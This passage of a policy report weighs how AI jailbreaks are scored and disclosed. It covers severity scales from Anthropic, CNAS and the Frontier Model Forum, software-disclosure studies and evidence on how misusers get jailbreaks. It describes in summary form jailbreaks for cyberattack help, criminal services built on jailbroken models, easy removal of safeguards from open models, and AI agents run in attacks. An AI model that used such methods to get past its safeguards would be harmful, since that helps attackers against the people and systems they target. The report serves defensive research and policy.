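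- Ease of weaponization (W) is how little effort and skill with AI models it takes to get from the technique to a working attack.
- Discoverability (D) is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique.

The provisional level depends on the total:

total = G + B + W + D

If G is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad, easy or public it is. Otherwise the total sets a minimum rating, which Anthropic can raise if, for example, no quick fix exists or the jailbreak combines dangerously with another.

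Anthropic illustrates the rule about capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw disclosed in December 2021 in widely used logging software. Two of its examples assume that a jailbroken model finds the flaw that month, when no other tool can. These count as severe because the model would have given attackers a way into a great many systems. In a third example, a jailbroken model finds the same flaw today. Every security scanner can now detect Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero and the level drops to CJS-0.

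By the same reasoning, Amazon's jailbreak would presumably be CJS-0, because weaker models found the same flaws. The company that lost the most from the June order helped write a scale that would give little weight to the jailbreak that caused it. The scale's central idea is still reasonable, because a jailbreak that reveals only what any scanner can find is a poor reason to withdraw a product.

Measuring a jailbreak against other tools has a drawback, though. If one vendor releases a capable model with poor safeguards, attackers can already get whatever help that model gives, so a jailbreak that gets the same help from a well-protected model scores lower. Each vendor can then truthfully say that the jailbreak of its own model added nothing, even though attackers as a group have more help than before.

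### How secrecy lowers the score

On the discoverability axis, a public technique gets the full score, while one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential can get zero. This makes sense as a measure of immediate danger, because attackers cannot use a technique they don't have, but Anthropic also proposes to use the severity level to decide how urgently it responds. Keeping a technique confidential may therefore lower the priority of the fix, which gives a finder who wants action a reason to publish. Vendors and researchers had the same dispute over software in 2000. Anthropic could avoid repeating it by promising a deadline for every confirmed report and using the severity score only to shorten that deadline.

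Amazon's jailbreak could fall under two conflicting rules in Anthropic's draft. The draft gives the full score to a technique so easy to find that it might as well be public, and asking for a repair surely qualifies. But before June 12 a trusted partner held the technique, which could justify a zero. The draft does not say which rule takes priority. The ease of finding it should probably win, because a finder's silence cannot stop other people from having the same idea. Anthropic would also decide who counts as a trusted reporter, and an independent jailbreaker who often publishes might not qualify, however carefully they kept this particular secret.

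### Two other scales

CNAS had proposed four axes of its own on June 26, while Fable 5 was still offline. The Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of a third scale in November. In Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, Ferreira calls the Forum's scale strikingly similar to Anthropic's draft. Anthropic is a founding member of the Forum, but Ferreira could not confirm that the company helped write the new version.

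| | Anthropic's draft | CNAS | Frontier Model Forum 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker gains | Capability gain | Unlocks | Capability gain |
| How widely the jailbreak works | Breadth | Universality | Capability scope |
| Effort needed to use it | Ease of weaponization | No separate axis | Ease of deployment |
| Whether it lasts through long tasks | No separate axis | Depth | No separate axis |
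| Who can get it | Discoverability | Diffusion | Ease of discovery |
| Result | Level from 0 to 4 | No numerical score | Four scores from 0 to 3, combined into a rating from low to critical |
| Subject | Cyberattacks | Any dangerous use | Cyberattacks |

Of the three scales, only the CNAS scale has an axis for depth, which separates a jailbreak that works for one answer from one that keeps working through a long conversation or an agent's task. This distinction is useful now that models work for hours by themselves. The UK AI Security Institute's jailbreak of Fable 5 became more worrying when the institute extended it from single exchanges to agents, a change the other two scales could reflect only indirectly.

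The Forum groups its four scores into severity and likelihood. Kumari writes in *Explained* that the aim is to help organisations decide which jailbreaks to fix first. Capability gain limits the final rating in both directions, so a jailbreak that offers nothing beyond existing tools can't rate highly just because it is easy to use. A jailbreak gets the top score for capability gain if it makes a model about as useful for cyberattacks as one with no safeguards. To get the top score for scope, a technique must work, without redesign, on at least two unrelated kinds of attack.

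The three scales treat secrecy differently. On the Forum's scale, as Tom's Hardware describes it, a jailbreak scores zero for ease of discovery if finding it takes a lot of money, privileged access or special equipment, and three if anybody can look it up. That score depends on how hard the jailbreak is to find, while the score in Anthropic's draft also depends on whether the finder has kept it quiet. A simple technique known to one discreet researcher could score zero under Anthropic's draft but should score higher under the Forum's rule.

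CNAS distinguishes between publishing a technique and publishing a working prompt, which it treats as wider diffusion. Icaro Lab published only the technique when it announced the poetry attack and withheld the poems. By Anthropic's measure, withholding them might have made no difference, since the technique was public either way.

CNAS also wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to run a permanent process for jailbreak reports. They would reproduce each jailbreak, test it on other companies' models, rate its severity and authorise public disclosure. The tests would have been very useful in June. Giving officials a say over disclosure is more troubling, because a security agency may have its own reasons to keep a flaw secret. CNAS does not set a time limit for the decision, whereas a coordinator such as CERT/CC publishes on a known timetable even if the vendor objects.

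Vendors and officials do not yet have a settled scale. The Forum is taking comments until December 21, 2026, and advises against relying on version 1.0 in the meantime.

### Pliny the Liberator withholds a jailbreak

In July 2026 the jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator, who usually publishes such work, claimed to have a universal jailbreak but said it would stay private, citing the political climate. Other researchers who withhold details mostly do so to keep them from attackers, while Pliny was at least partly concerned about how people in power might react.

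Nobody can check a universal jailbreak that its finder keeps private. The nearest independent evidence comes from FAR.AI, the nonprofit Gleave runs, which tested four leading models that month. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) describes 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided ones on each model, all built from more than 60 publicly documented techniques. An attack counted as universal if it succeeded on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in one area, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons.

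FAR.AI found a universal jailbreak of xAI's Grok 4.5 for about $58 and one of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro for about $278. It found none for Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,200. This doesn't refute Pliny, because a skilled jailbreaker may know techniques that are not public. Failing to find a universal jailbreak is also weak evidence that none exists. A few days later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave mentioned one that had gotten GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

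Pliny's announcement might still be useful as a public warning, but only if people believe it. A cryptographic commitment to the prompt, of the kind Schwarz used, would have let Pliny prove later that the prompt existed in July. Telling the vendor matters more, because if a finder withholds a working jailbreak from the vendor as well as the public, the vendor cannot fix it and anyone who rediscovers it can use it.

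### Reporting or silence?

The June order gave vendors a strong reason to hear about jailbreaks before the government does. On the day the controls ended, Anthropic announced a public programme on HackerOne for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 and said it was forming a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. If Barton-Cooper and Gleave are right that outside pressure explains the programme's open terms, fear of a shutdown has improved reporting at one company for one kind of jailbreak.

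Vendors also now have a reason to play down the jailbreak reports they receive. A company that rates a jailbreak as critical risks bad publicity, and officials may also treat the rating as grounds for an order. A published severity scale makes it harder for a company to understate a jailbreak unnoticed, provided that outsiders can see both the scores and the evidence for them.

Anthropic has promised to tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks, so someone who reports one can no longer assume that it will stay between them and the vendor. A security specialist who relies on Fable 5 may hesitate to send a report that could get the model switched off. Because the June order barred foreign nationals, a researcher from another country could even lose access to the model they had helped to make safer, and be unable to check the fix. But a finder whom a vendor ignores can now threaten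 to take the report to the government, which is a much stronger threat than a blank entry in a CERT/CC note, though a rival company could make the same threat for worse reasons.

Money may matter to some finders as well. Barton-Cooper and Gleave recall that Anthropic warned earlier that a malicious researcher might sell a jailbreak on the black market if there were no legitimate, well-paid channels. Anthropic's cyber programme is a legitimate channel, but it doesn't pay finders.

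OpenAI delayed the general release of its GPT-5.6 models and introduced them in stages. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* guessed that the Fable affair had scared the company, while Lawfare later reported that OpenAI had limited the release at the government's request. A staged release gives trusted testers time to report problems before the public gets access, while a shutdown would still affect far fewer people.

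On this evidence, the threat of a shutdown seems to make vendors more eager to receive reports and some finders less willing to publish. Its effect on private reporting is unknown, because Pliny is only one person and we would not know about anyone who found a jailbreak and told nobody. The government could probably reduce the pressure to stay silent by promising that, unless an attack is already under way, it will compare what a reported jailbreak produces with what other available models produce before it restricts anything. Anthropic's comparison in June used a few code samples on about eight models, and a prepared agency could run a similar test in a day or two.

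## What software security has measured about disclosure and attacks

Researchers who hold back an attack assume that publishing it would increase misuse. Software security researchers have tested this assumption for longer than those in any other field, counting attacks on secret and published flaws since the early 2000s. Attacks usually rise once a flaw is public, but studies have reached different conclusions about how much they rise and whether delaying publication reduces the total number of attacks or only postpones them.

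### Attacks before and after publication

Research on zero-day attacks, which exploit a flaw before it is public, reports the largest increase. Bilge and Dumitras (2013), in *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks*, summarise their 2012 study of 11 million Windows computers that ran Symantec's security software. They took publicly known flaws and looked up the malicious files Symantec had linked to each one. Then they searched download records going back to February 2008 for the date a customer first received one of those files. If that date came before the flaw was made public, they had found a zero-day attack.

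A study of 11 million computers found 18 flaws that attackers had used before the flaws became public. Nobody had previously known about the early attacks on 11 of them. The attacks went on for an average of 312 days before publication, and the longest lasted 30 months. Attacks on 15 of the 18 flaws affected fewer than 1,000 computers each.

After these flaws were published, Symantec recorded between 183 and 85,000 more malicious files a day exploiting them. Bilge and Dumitras describe this as a rise in attacks of up to 100,000 times. They counted distinct files, and an attacker can repackage one exploit as many files, which could inflate the count. However, they doubt that repackaging explains the whole increase.

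A bigger problem is that criminals had working exploits for all 18 flaws before they were published. Publishing a flaw that nobody has yet exploited may have a much smaller effect. Some of these flaws may also have become public because somebody noticed that attacks were growing. The study had no comparison group to separate these explanations.

Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, compared the change in attacks on published software flaws with the change in attacks on flaws that were still secret. Their records came from 14 honeypots, computers that exist only to attract attacks. Honeypots have no legitimate users, so attempts to break in are easy to identify. The team picked 328 flaws at random from a public database and counted the attacks on each during nine periods of about a week between November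 2002 and December 2003. Some of the flaws were still secret for part of that time, which made the comparison possible.

By this comparison, publication added 0.74 attacks per computer per day. A regression that compared each flaw with itself over time gave an estimate of only 0.11, and the true effect may be zero.

The larger figure is unreliable because it is an average of eight comparisons between successive periods, and one appears to have the wrong sign. Attacks on published flaws fell from 2.24 a day in the third period to 0.28 in the fourth, but the paper's table lists this as a rise of 1.96. Correcting that entry reduces the average from 0.74 to about 0.25.

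The sample was also small, since only 44 of the 328 flaws attracted any attacks. Honeypots miss attackers who target a particular organisation, and the team could not tell whether the attacks would have succeeded against a real, protected system.

### Private reporting compared with immediate publication

A researcher usually chooses between telling the vendor first and telling everyone at once, so comparing those two options is more useful than comparing publication with permanent secrecy. Some evidence comes from vulnerability markets, where companies such as iDefense and the Zero Day Initiative pay people for reports of flaws, pass the reports to vendors, and protect their own subscribers in the meantime.

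Ransbotham, Mitra and Ramsey (2008), in *Are Markets for Vulnerabilities Effective?*, studied 2.4 billion alerts from 2006 and 2007 at several thousand clients of one security company. The alerts came from intrusion detection systems, which watch a network for traffic that matches known attacks. The researchers had full data on 1,252 flaws, and attackers exploited 153 of them.

Flaws reported through a market produced about 27% fewer alerts than other flaws. They also seemed to be exploited later. Their risk of a first attack was about 73% lower in the first week after publication and about 55% lower in the first month. Both results are weak because attackers exploited only 39 flaws in total within a week and 74 within a month. Over the full two years, the 2008 analysis found no clear difference in the chance of exploitation, although a later version of it found that market disclosure reduced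 the risk.

The markets also handled different kinds of flaws. For example, the flaws they handled were less often exploitable over a network, which would make them less attractive to many attackers. Ransbotham and colleagues adjusted for this and other recorded characteristics, but could not adjust for any that the databases left out.

Ransbotham and Mitra's *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015) used data from 960 firms to compare flaws that finders announced publicly with flaws that they first reported privately. The two write on LSE's business blog that attacks on the publicly announced flaws started and ended sooner, and that the total number of attacks was about the same. An earlier version of the paper, *The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume*, found slightly fewer attacks in total after immediate disclosure, though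 the attacks reached slightly more firms.

They think attacks ended sooner because full disclosure also made defenders act sooner, which led attackers to move on to other flaws. They don't conclude that private reporting is better.

Equal numbers of alerts probably understate the benefit of waiting, however. Alerts count attempts, and an attempt two days after publication is more likely to succeed than one two months later, when more firms have installed a patch. Immediate disclosure therefore suits a firm with a good security team much better than one that updates its software twice a year.

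### Pressure on vendors and the value of details

Supporters of full disclosure say that publicity makes vendors work faster. Arora and colleagues tested this in 2005 using CERT/CC's notes and a public database of flaws. They found that early disclosure led vendors to release patches sooner, and that vendors were faster still with flaws that CERT/CC disclosed. CERT/CC writes to vendors before it publishes, so private coordination with a deadline may explain some of the speed that people attribute to publicity. In a mathematical model by some of the same researchers, this middle course works better than either secrecy or instant disclosure.

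Patches can also help attackers. In the honeypot data, the first attack came an average of 40 days after a flaw was published without a patch, and 16 days after a flaw was published with one. Attackers may have learned about the flaws by studying the patches. But vendors may also have been quickest to patch the flaws that attackers wanted most, which would produce the same pattern.

These studies provide much less evidence about withholding exploits than about embargoes. Arora and colleagues recorded whether exploit code was available, but their estimate of its effect is too imprecise to use. The market study's closest evidence is about signatures, the patterns intrusion detection systems use to recognise an attack. If a signature was available when a flaw became public, the odds that attackers would exploit the flaw were about three times as high. Ransbotham and colleagues see this as some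 evidence that attackers study signatures to learn how an attack works. It seems just as likely that security companies write signatures first for the flaws they expect attackers to exploit.

### How often somebody else finds the same flaw

An embargo protects people only while nobody else finds the flaw. In 2017 the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, published an analysis of a private collection of zero-days (*Study examines 200 real-world 'zero-day' software vulnerabilities*, 2017). The flaws stayed secret for an average of 6.9 years (SiliconANGLE, 2017). A quarter became public within a year and a half, and another quarter stayed secret for more than nine and a half years. No characteristic of a flaw predicted how long it would stay secret, according to Technology Decisions' *Zero-day software vulnerabilities revealed*.

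In 2017, RAND estimated that outsiders find about 5.7% of a collection of undisclosed software flaws within a year. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris estimated 15 to 20% that same year, using more than 4,300 flaws in software such as the Chrome and Firefox browsers.

The two teams studied different kinds of flaw. RAND's collection held flaws that somebody had turned into working exploits and kept, so it probably contained more hard-to-find ones. Browser makers pay for reports and attract many testers, who are likely to find the same flaws. Neither figure includes rediscovery by attackers who never tell anyone, which is the kind that matters most to users.

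The estimated rediscovery rate also depends on the method used. If flaws became public at a steady rate, an average life of 6.9 years would mean that about 13% became public each year, more than twice RAND's rediscovery figure. At that rate, a quarter of the flaws would become public within two years and a quarter would last more than 9.6 years, which fits the rest of RAND's data quite well.

People may rediscover simple attacks on AI models much faster than software flaws, because anybody with an account can try prompts on a chatbot, while finding a flaw in a browser takes training. Other people rediscovered both the ChatGPT attack and the model-stealing attack during their embargoes. But two cases are too few to estimate a rate, and researchers are more likely to mention a rediscovery than its absence.

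### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. Suppose a flaw in a hosted AI model draws 2 abuses a day while it is private and 200 a day once it is public, and the vendor needs 30 days to fix it. The fix stops all abuse. The number of abuses that waiting avoids is

(public rate − private rate) × days until the fix = (200 − 2) × 30 = 5,940

The table changes one or two assumptions at a time.

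| Situation | Abuses if published at once | Abuses if the researcher waits | Avoided by waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fix takes 30 days either way | 6,000 | 60 | 5,940 |
| As above, with a 50% chance that somebody else publishes within the 30 days | 6,000 | about 1,715 | about 4,285 |
| Publicity cuts the time to fix from 30 days to 10 | 2,000 | 60 | 1,940 |
| The vendor takes a year in private but 3 days under publicity | 600 | 730 | −130 |
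| No fix, the vendor retires the model after a year, and the researcher waits 30 days | 73,000 | 67,060 | 5,940 |
| No fix, the vendor retires the model after a year, and the researcher waits until then | 73,000 | 730 | 72,270 |

At either of the 2017 rates, a flaw is unlikely to be rediscovered during a 30-day embargo. The chance is about 0.5% at a yearly rate of 5.7% and about 1.8% at a yearly rate of 20%, so the expected loss is less than 1% of the 5,940. Over five years of secrecy, the chances rise to 25% and 67%. Rediscovery is therefore a much better argument against indefinite secrecy, such as an NDA with no end date, than against a short embargo.

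In this example, waiting to publish keeps most of its benefit even with a 50% chance that someone else finds the flaw within a month, assuming the other finder publishes it. If a criminal finds it instead and quietly abuses it 200 times a day, waiting prevents no abuse from that day on, and users don't know that they need to protect themselves.

Publishing at once is justified only if publicity makes the vendor fix the flaw much sooner. If the vendor would fix it in 30 days anyway, users suffer 60 abuses during the wait, and publication would cause that many in about seven hours. Immediate publication leads to fewer abuses only when the vendor would otherwise do very little, as in the row where the repair takes a year. A deadline can create much of the same pressure with less harm. If the researcher sets a 45-day deadline and the vendor finishes on day 44, users suffer 88 abuses instead of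 the 600 that immediate publication would cause.

When no fix exists and the model stays online indefinitely, delaying publication only postpones the period of heavy abuse. But if the model is due to be retired, each day of delay shortens that period by a day. This supports publishing after the model is shut down, provided the attack does not work on its successor. Delay does not have this benefit for an open-weight model, because its developer cannot shut down every copy.

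The result depends mostly on the jump from 2 to 200 abuses a day. A hundredfold increase is modest compared with the largest increases Bilge and Dumitras measured, but far greater than any in the honeypot study. If publication only doubled the abuse, to 4 a day, waiting 30 days would avoid 60 abuses. If waiting didn't change the total number of attacks, as Ransbotham and Mitra found, its main benefit would be that the attacks came later, when defences were better.

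### AI models and shorter deadlines

AI models can now find software flaws, which gives vendors and attackers less time. Meserole (2026) traces this change for a congressional subcommittee in *The AI Security Landscape*. In the summer of 2024, an AI agent found and patched a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database, during a US government competition. A year later, Google's Big Sleep agent had found about 20 previously unknown flaws in open-source software. By June 2026, Anthropic's Mythos had become the first model to complete every task in CyBench, a test of finding and exploiting flaws without human help. Groups linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea already use AI agents in their attacks.

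Turning a patch into an attack requires working out what the patch changed and then writing an exploit. Models that can do both should shorten this work from days to hours, at least for simple flaws. Meserole's examples concern what models can do, so they don't establish how soon attacks now follow a patch. The honeypots' 16-day average is more than 20 years old and probably far too long for 2026.

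Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* includes a 30-day deadline for serious flaws that the company's models find, starting in January 2027. Until then, the deadline is 90 days.

| Situation | What Anthropic plans to do |
|---|---|
| Critical or high severity | Share details publicly after 30 days, or once there is a patch if that is sooner |
| Lower severity | The same, after 45 days |
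| Attackers already use the flaw | Allow 7 days for a patch or other protection, with a possible 7 more |
| The vendor is making progress near the deadline | Consider 14 extra days on request |
| The vendor has not replied after 15 days | Bring in an outside coordinator and keep to the deadline |
| A patch is available | Usually wait 30 more days before publishing full technical details |

CERT/CC doubts that a deadline shorter than 45 days would help, but 30 days may be more realistic now that AI can both find flaws and write patches. Anthropic has a person check each finding before reporting it, and includes a suggested patch when it has one. A short deadline also makes more sense if other people have similar models, since they are more likely to find the same flaw. The rediscovery rates from 2017 are based on human researchers and may soon be badly out of date.

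Withholding technical details for an extra 30 days after a patch is meant to protect users who are slow to install it, but this works only if attackers need those details. In open-source software anyone can read the patch, and an attacker with a capable model may not need anything else. The delay probably still stops some less skilled attackers, but users who wait 30 days to install the patch are taking a risk.

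Anthropic also promises not to send a project more reports than its maintainers can absorb, though this limit doesn't cover flaws that attackers already use. The limit matters because full disclosure seems to do more harm when many flaws are being reported at once, according to Ransbotham and Mitra's 2015 study. On the LSE blog, they add that disclosure may help defenders less when they are already overburdened. A model that finds hundreds of flaws in a week could overwhelm a small volunteer project, and a 30-day deadline on each flaw would make this worse.

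### Does the case for openness carry over to AI?

Shevlane and Dafoe warn that the case for openness in software security may not apply to AI. Their warning depends partly on whether an adequate defence is possible and whether other people would make the same discovery anyway.

They wrote before the public had chatbots to attack, and the cases since 2023 allow a partial test of their argument. Their warning about defences holds up well for open-weight models and for attacks such as the poems, where blocking one wording leaves many others available. It fits the model-stealing attack less well, because Google and OpenAI could hinder that attack by changing their interfaces.

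A hosted model is in one respect better suited to disclosure than ordinary software, because the vendor's fix reaches every user at once. The firms Ransbotham and Mitra studied had to install countermeasures one by one, and attackers could exploit the firms that were late. Attackers also can't take a hosted model's new filter apart to find the flaw, though they can probe it from outside, as Dropbox's engineers did. A 30-day delay after the vendor's own fix is therefore useful mainly when the attack also works on other companies' models.

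Even if the higher estimate from 2017 is right, at least four out of five software flaws are not rediscovered within a year. This weakens the claim that secrecy achieves little. That claim seems to fit simple jailbreaks better than software, but it fits specialist attacks such as boundary point jailbreaking much less well.

The software evidence supports a short embargo when a vendor can block an attack on its hosted model, but gives little support for long secrecy about a trick that anyone might guess. It offers almost no guidance on attacks that are hard to find and impossible to fix, because most software flaws can be patched. Shevlane and Dafoe advise AI researchers to look at a broad set of neighbouring fields, which is probably better for such attacks than relying on software alone.

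An AI vendor could measure the effect of disclosure more directly than any of these teams did. Arora and colleagues had to set up computers and wait for attackers, and Bilge and Dumitras had to infer attacks from downloaded files. A company that runs its own model can search its records for a reported prompt and close variants of it in the weeks before and after publication. It would miss attackers who completely reworded the prompt, and it could not see what people did with open-weight models. But even a few such counts, published after the flaws were fixed, would replace the invented 2 and 200 with measured numbers.

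## How people who misuse AI get their methods

Leaving a prompt out of a paper reduces misuse only if somebody would otherwise have copied it. Most of the evidence suggests that people who misuse AI get their methods from other sources, such as online forums, models with weak safeguards, and software written for security testing. That evidence is patchy, though, and very little of it traces a method back to whoever invented it.

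### Attackers before chatbots

Academic attacks on machine learning often use gradients, which are calculated from a model's parameters and show which small change to an input would alter the answer most. The 2023 suffix attack uses them. At a research seminar in July 2022, several people from industry said that real attackers simply guess instead.

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, searched the AI Incident Database and found no incident that involved gradients. They then asked a security company for records from its deep-learning phishing detector, which could not confidently classify about 9,000 web pages in July 2022. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the detector's training data. In a small subset of the rest, the team found tricks that have been known for decades. The paper comes with screenshots of 100 evasive pages, so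 others can check this judgement.

The sample contains only pages the detector was uncertain about, so it would miss a really good gradient attack. Such an attack would make the detector accept a page with high confidence, and nobody would then have sent that page to an expert. The team wrote "We cannot prove it (yet)" in its slides about whether real attackers compute gradients.

A 2021 contest gives some support to the industry view. Entrants had to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The teams in first and third place relied only on what they knew about phishing.

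*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), on systems that detect network intrusions, still cites Apruzzese and colleagues for the lack of real cases, without a new search. It also explains that such attacks are impractical because an outsider cannot see a deployed detector's parameters and usually cannot send it queries. Neither obstacle applies in the same way to open-weight models or public chatbots, so their early finding is a poor guide to how people attack those systems.

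### Jailbreaks that circulate online

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected 15,140 prompts that people had shared between December 2022 and December 2023. They used 14 sources, including Reddit forums, Discord chat servers and prompt-sharing websites, and identified 1,405 of the prompts as jailbreaks. These came from 803 accounts. Nearly four in five of them posted only one jailbreak, while 28 kept refining jailbreaks for more than 100 days.

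Shen and colleagues looked only where people share prompts, so their sample cannot show how many jailbreaks began in research papers. Methods also seem to pass from the public to researchers. According to the team, researchers who generate jailbreaks automatically often start from ones that people have already posted.

The team tested 55 jailbreak prompts from the 11 largest families on three versions of GPT-3.5 to see how long they kept working. It used the prompts to ask questions about 13 subjects that OpenAI's rules restricted.

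| Version of GPT-3.5 | Average success of the 55 jailbreaks | Success of the best one |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| June 2023 | 67.1% | 99.7% |
| November 2023 | 10.3% | 47.7% |

The largest families of jailbreaks had begun to circulate by early 2023, so OpenAI left well-known public ones working for months, even though its staff could read them as easily as anyone else. One of the most effective had been online for more than 240 days. The November version of OpenAI's model was much better protected, but attackers could still get past it by lightly rewording existing jailbreaks, which raised the best success rate from 47.7% to as much as 85.7%.

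These averages include subjects such as political campaigning and legal advice, where a jailbreak was often unnecessary. The March version answered 41% of all questions without one. For questions about illegal activity, plain requests succeeded 5.3% of the time and the jailbreaks 51.7%, so jailbreaks made more difference where the potential harm was greater.

Some jailbreakers also withhold their work, but for different reasons from researchers. Members of one Discord group asked each other not to post prompts publicly, to avoid detection. Their jailbreaks took 109 days to reach prompt-sharing websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. The Indian Express reports that some people keep new jailbreaks to themselves so they can use them before AI companies close the loopholes. Obscure prompts can be very effective. When Shen and colleagues tested 129 prompts from outside the largest prompt families,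 16 succeeded more than 95% of the time, and half of those came from Discord.

The 803 account holders who shared jailbreaks did not necessarily misuse them. Many may have been hobbyists who enjoyed beating the safeguards, and the study did not track what anyone did with the answers.

### What criminals sold in 2023

The best evidence about actual criminals comes from *Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024). The researchers searched nine underground markets and forums for AI services, found 14 on sale, and obtained nine, mostly by buying them. They used each service's source code, network traffic and style of answers to identify the model it ran on.

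| What the service turned out to be | Number |
|---|---|
| A jailbreak prompt, or a commercial model behind one | 4 |
| An older OpenAI model that complied without a jailbreak | 3 |
| An open-weight model without safeguards | 1 |
| GPT-3.5 with no jailbreak identified | 1 |
| Unknown, because the team never got access | 5 |

The paper is inconsistent about one of the four services in the first row. Its summary table lists the service as having an uncensored model, but the later analysis found GPT-3.5 and a jailbreak, which seems better supported.

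Fewer than half of the nine services depended on a jailbreak. Three relied on older models that OpenAI still offered through its developer interface, and those services would have stopped working when OpenAI shut the models down on January 4, 2024. Retiring the models did more to stop those three services than withholding any prompt could have.

Jailbreaks were far more common among the free tools. Lin and colleagues also studied 198 malicious chatbots built on two ordinary hosting platforms. All but two of the chatbots ran on commercial models, including 174 on GPT-3.5. The team could read the jailbreak prompts behind nearly all of them.

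The team recovered 182 different jailbreak prompts and compared them with 744 public ones. The two sets used similar vocabulary, and one paid service seemed to rely on a close variant of a prompt from a public jailbreak website, so criminals were apparently selling something people could have found for free. But similar vocabulary doesn't establish who copied whom, and the team did not look for prompts from academic papers.

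The services the criminals sold were not very good. They wrote 50 programs to exploit two known software flaws, and none worked against those flaws. In a test with 83 people, participants recognised 78% of the services' phishing emails, compared with 69% of ordinary phishing emails from before ChatGPT. One service earned more than $28,000 in two months, yet never gave the researchers the access they had paid for. Models have improved greatly since then, so these results are a poor guide to what a similar service could do in 2026.

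Lin and colleagues published all 182 jailbreak prompts to help vendors improve their filters. Most of these were already visible to anyone who found the right chatbot, but the team had extracted 52 from tools that kept them hidden. Publishing those 52 revealed them to defenders and possibly to other criminals.

### What vendors can see

Vendors can see misuse of their own services better than any outside researcher can. Anthropic discovered by monitoring its users that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used Claude to try to break into the systems of about 30 companies and government agencies, according to The Indian Express.

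The law firm Mishcon de Reya describes what may be the same operation in *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*. A state-sponsored group connected Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to other software to build a system that could attack by itself. That takes engineering skill, and a published jailbreak could have supplied only part of what the group needed.

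The law firm Mishcon de Reya adds that the use of AI to improve phishing messages fell by 8.6% in Anthropic's data, and suggests that attackers have moved on to more serious uses. People who write phishing emails may instead have switched to models that Anthropic cannot monitor. The firm warns that skilled attackers may choose open-source models or other providers to avoid monitoring, so the data probably understate what the most capable attackers are doing.

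Chris Krebs, a former head of the main US cybersecurity agency, made a similar point when Anthropic's espionage case became public. Axios' *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here* (2025) quotes him saying that the case involved only one model and that "the rest are likely being similarly abused". This was an informed guess, since nobody can count abuse that a model's vendor has not looked for or has not reported.

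Cases like these don't show how often misusers draw on attack research. To find out, a vendor would have to record whether each attacker used a jailbreak or simply asked the model, whether any jailbreak was already public and where it first appeared, and whether the account was stolen or resold. The vendor has the prompts in its logs, so it could answer several of these questions by comparing the prompts with public collections such as the one Shen and colleagues built.

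### Cheap open models and resold access

On November 24, 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI. The agency blamed software that directs AI agents through an attack, combined with either cheap open models or commercial models accessed through illegal resellers, according to *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026). It did not mention any new jailbreak as a cause.

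Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quotes the agency as saying that the weaknesses attackers exploited were not new either, and that the agents' tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. The change was in speed, persistence and cost.

Eric Loui, an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike, gave a similar account at a conference that month. CrowdStrike tracks dozens of groups that increasingly leave decisions to AI agents. Many use older open models whose safeguards are easy to overcome, and if a model refuses, they can start a new session and try again. In an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, the attacker gave an AI agent only basic instructions, and it found and exploited a flaw within 90 minutes.

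People who want to misuse an open-weight model no longer need much skill to remove its safeguards. The Indian Express describes a free method that takes very little effort, and Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, said, "Now you can just do it from your phone." The method uses complex mathematics, so it probably draws more on technical research than on trial and error on a forum.

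Open models are also becoming more useful to attackers. The Chinese model Kimi 2.5 came out in late January 2026, about two months after Anthropic's Opus 4.5. In an independent evaluation that Lawfare cites, Kimi was competitive with Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on structured security tasks, but worse at finding and exploiting flaws. ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* reports that the NCSC has seen Russian cyber actors adapt and retrain open models for intelligence work.

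Other attackers buy what they need from underground markets, which now sell jailbroken models, custom models and AI hacking services, according to Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026). The trade that Lin and colleagues found in 2023 has continued, and its customers do not need to know how their supplier got past a model's safeguards.

The attack software that worries the NCSC is the clearest sign that publication can help criminals. Its makers designed it for legitimate security testing, but attackers adopted it. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* reports that the security company Infrawatch has tracked 10,848 services running such software on 8,105 machines. These counts presumably include honest testers, so they measure how widely people use the tools, not the number of attackers. Because these are complete programs,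 a criminal can use one without understanding the research behind it.

### Boko Haram and Russian cybercriminals

Barton-Cooper and Gleave pass on other people's reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members to jailbreak AI models for help with weapons and attack plans, and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks in hacking.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that some former members of Boko Haram said they were willing to use chemical or biological weapons. This suggests the original report relied at least partly on interviews with people who had left the group. Former members could know whether training took place but may not know where the instructors got their methods or how well the methods worked. If members learn from instructors, a jailbreak from a paper could reach people who had never heard of the paper, and so could one from Reddit or one that an instructor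 invented.

The claim about Russian criminals is only part of a sentence and includes no date, model or technique. It is separate from the NCSC's finding about Russian cyber actors, which concerns intelligence work and open models. Both claims are reasons to take jailbreaks seriously, but neither links an attack to published research.

### Old techniques that still work

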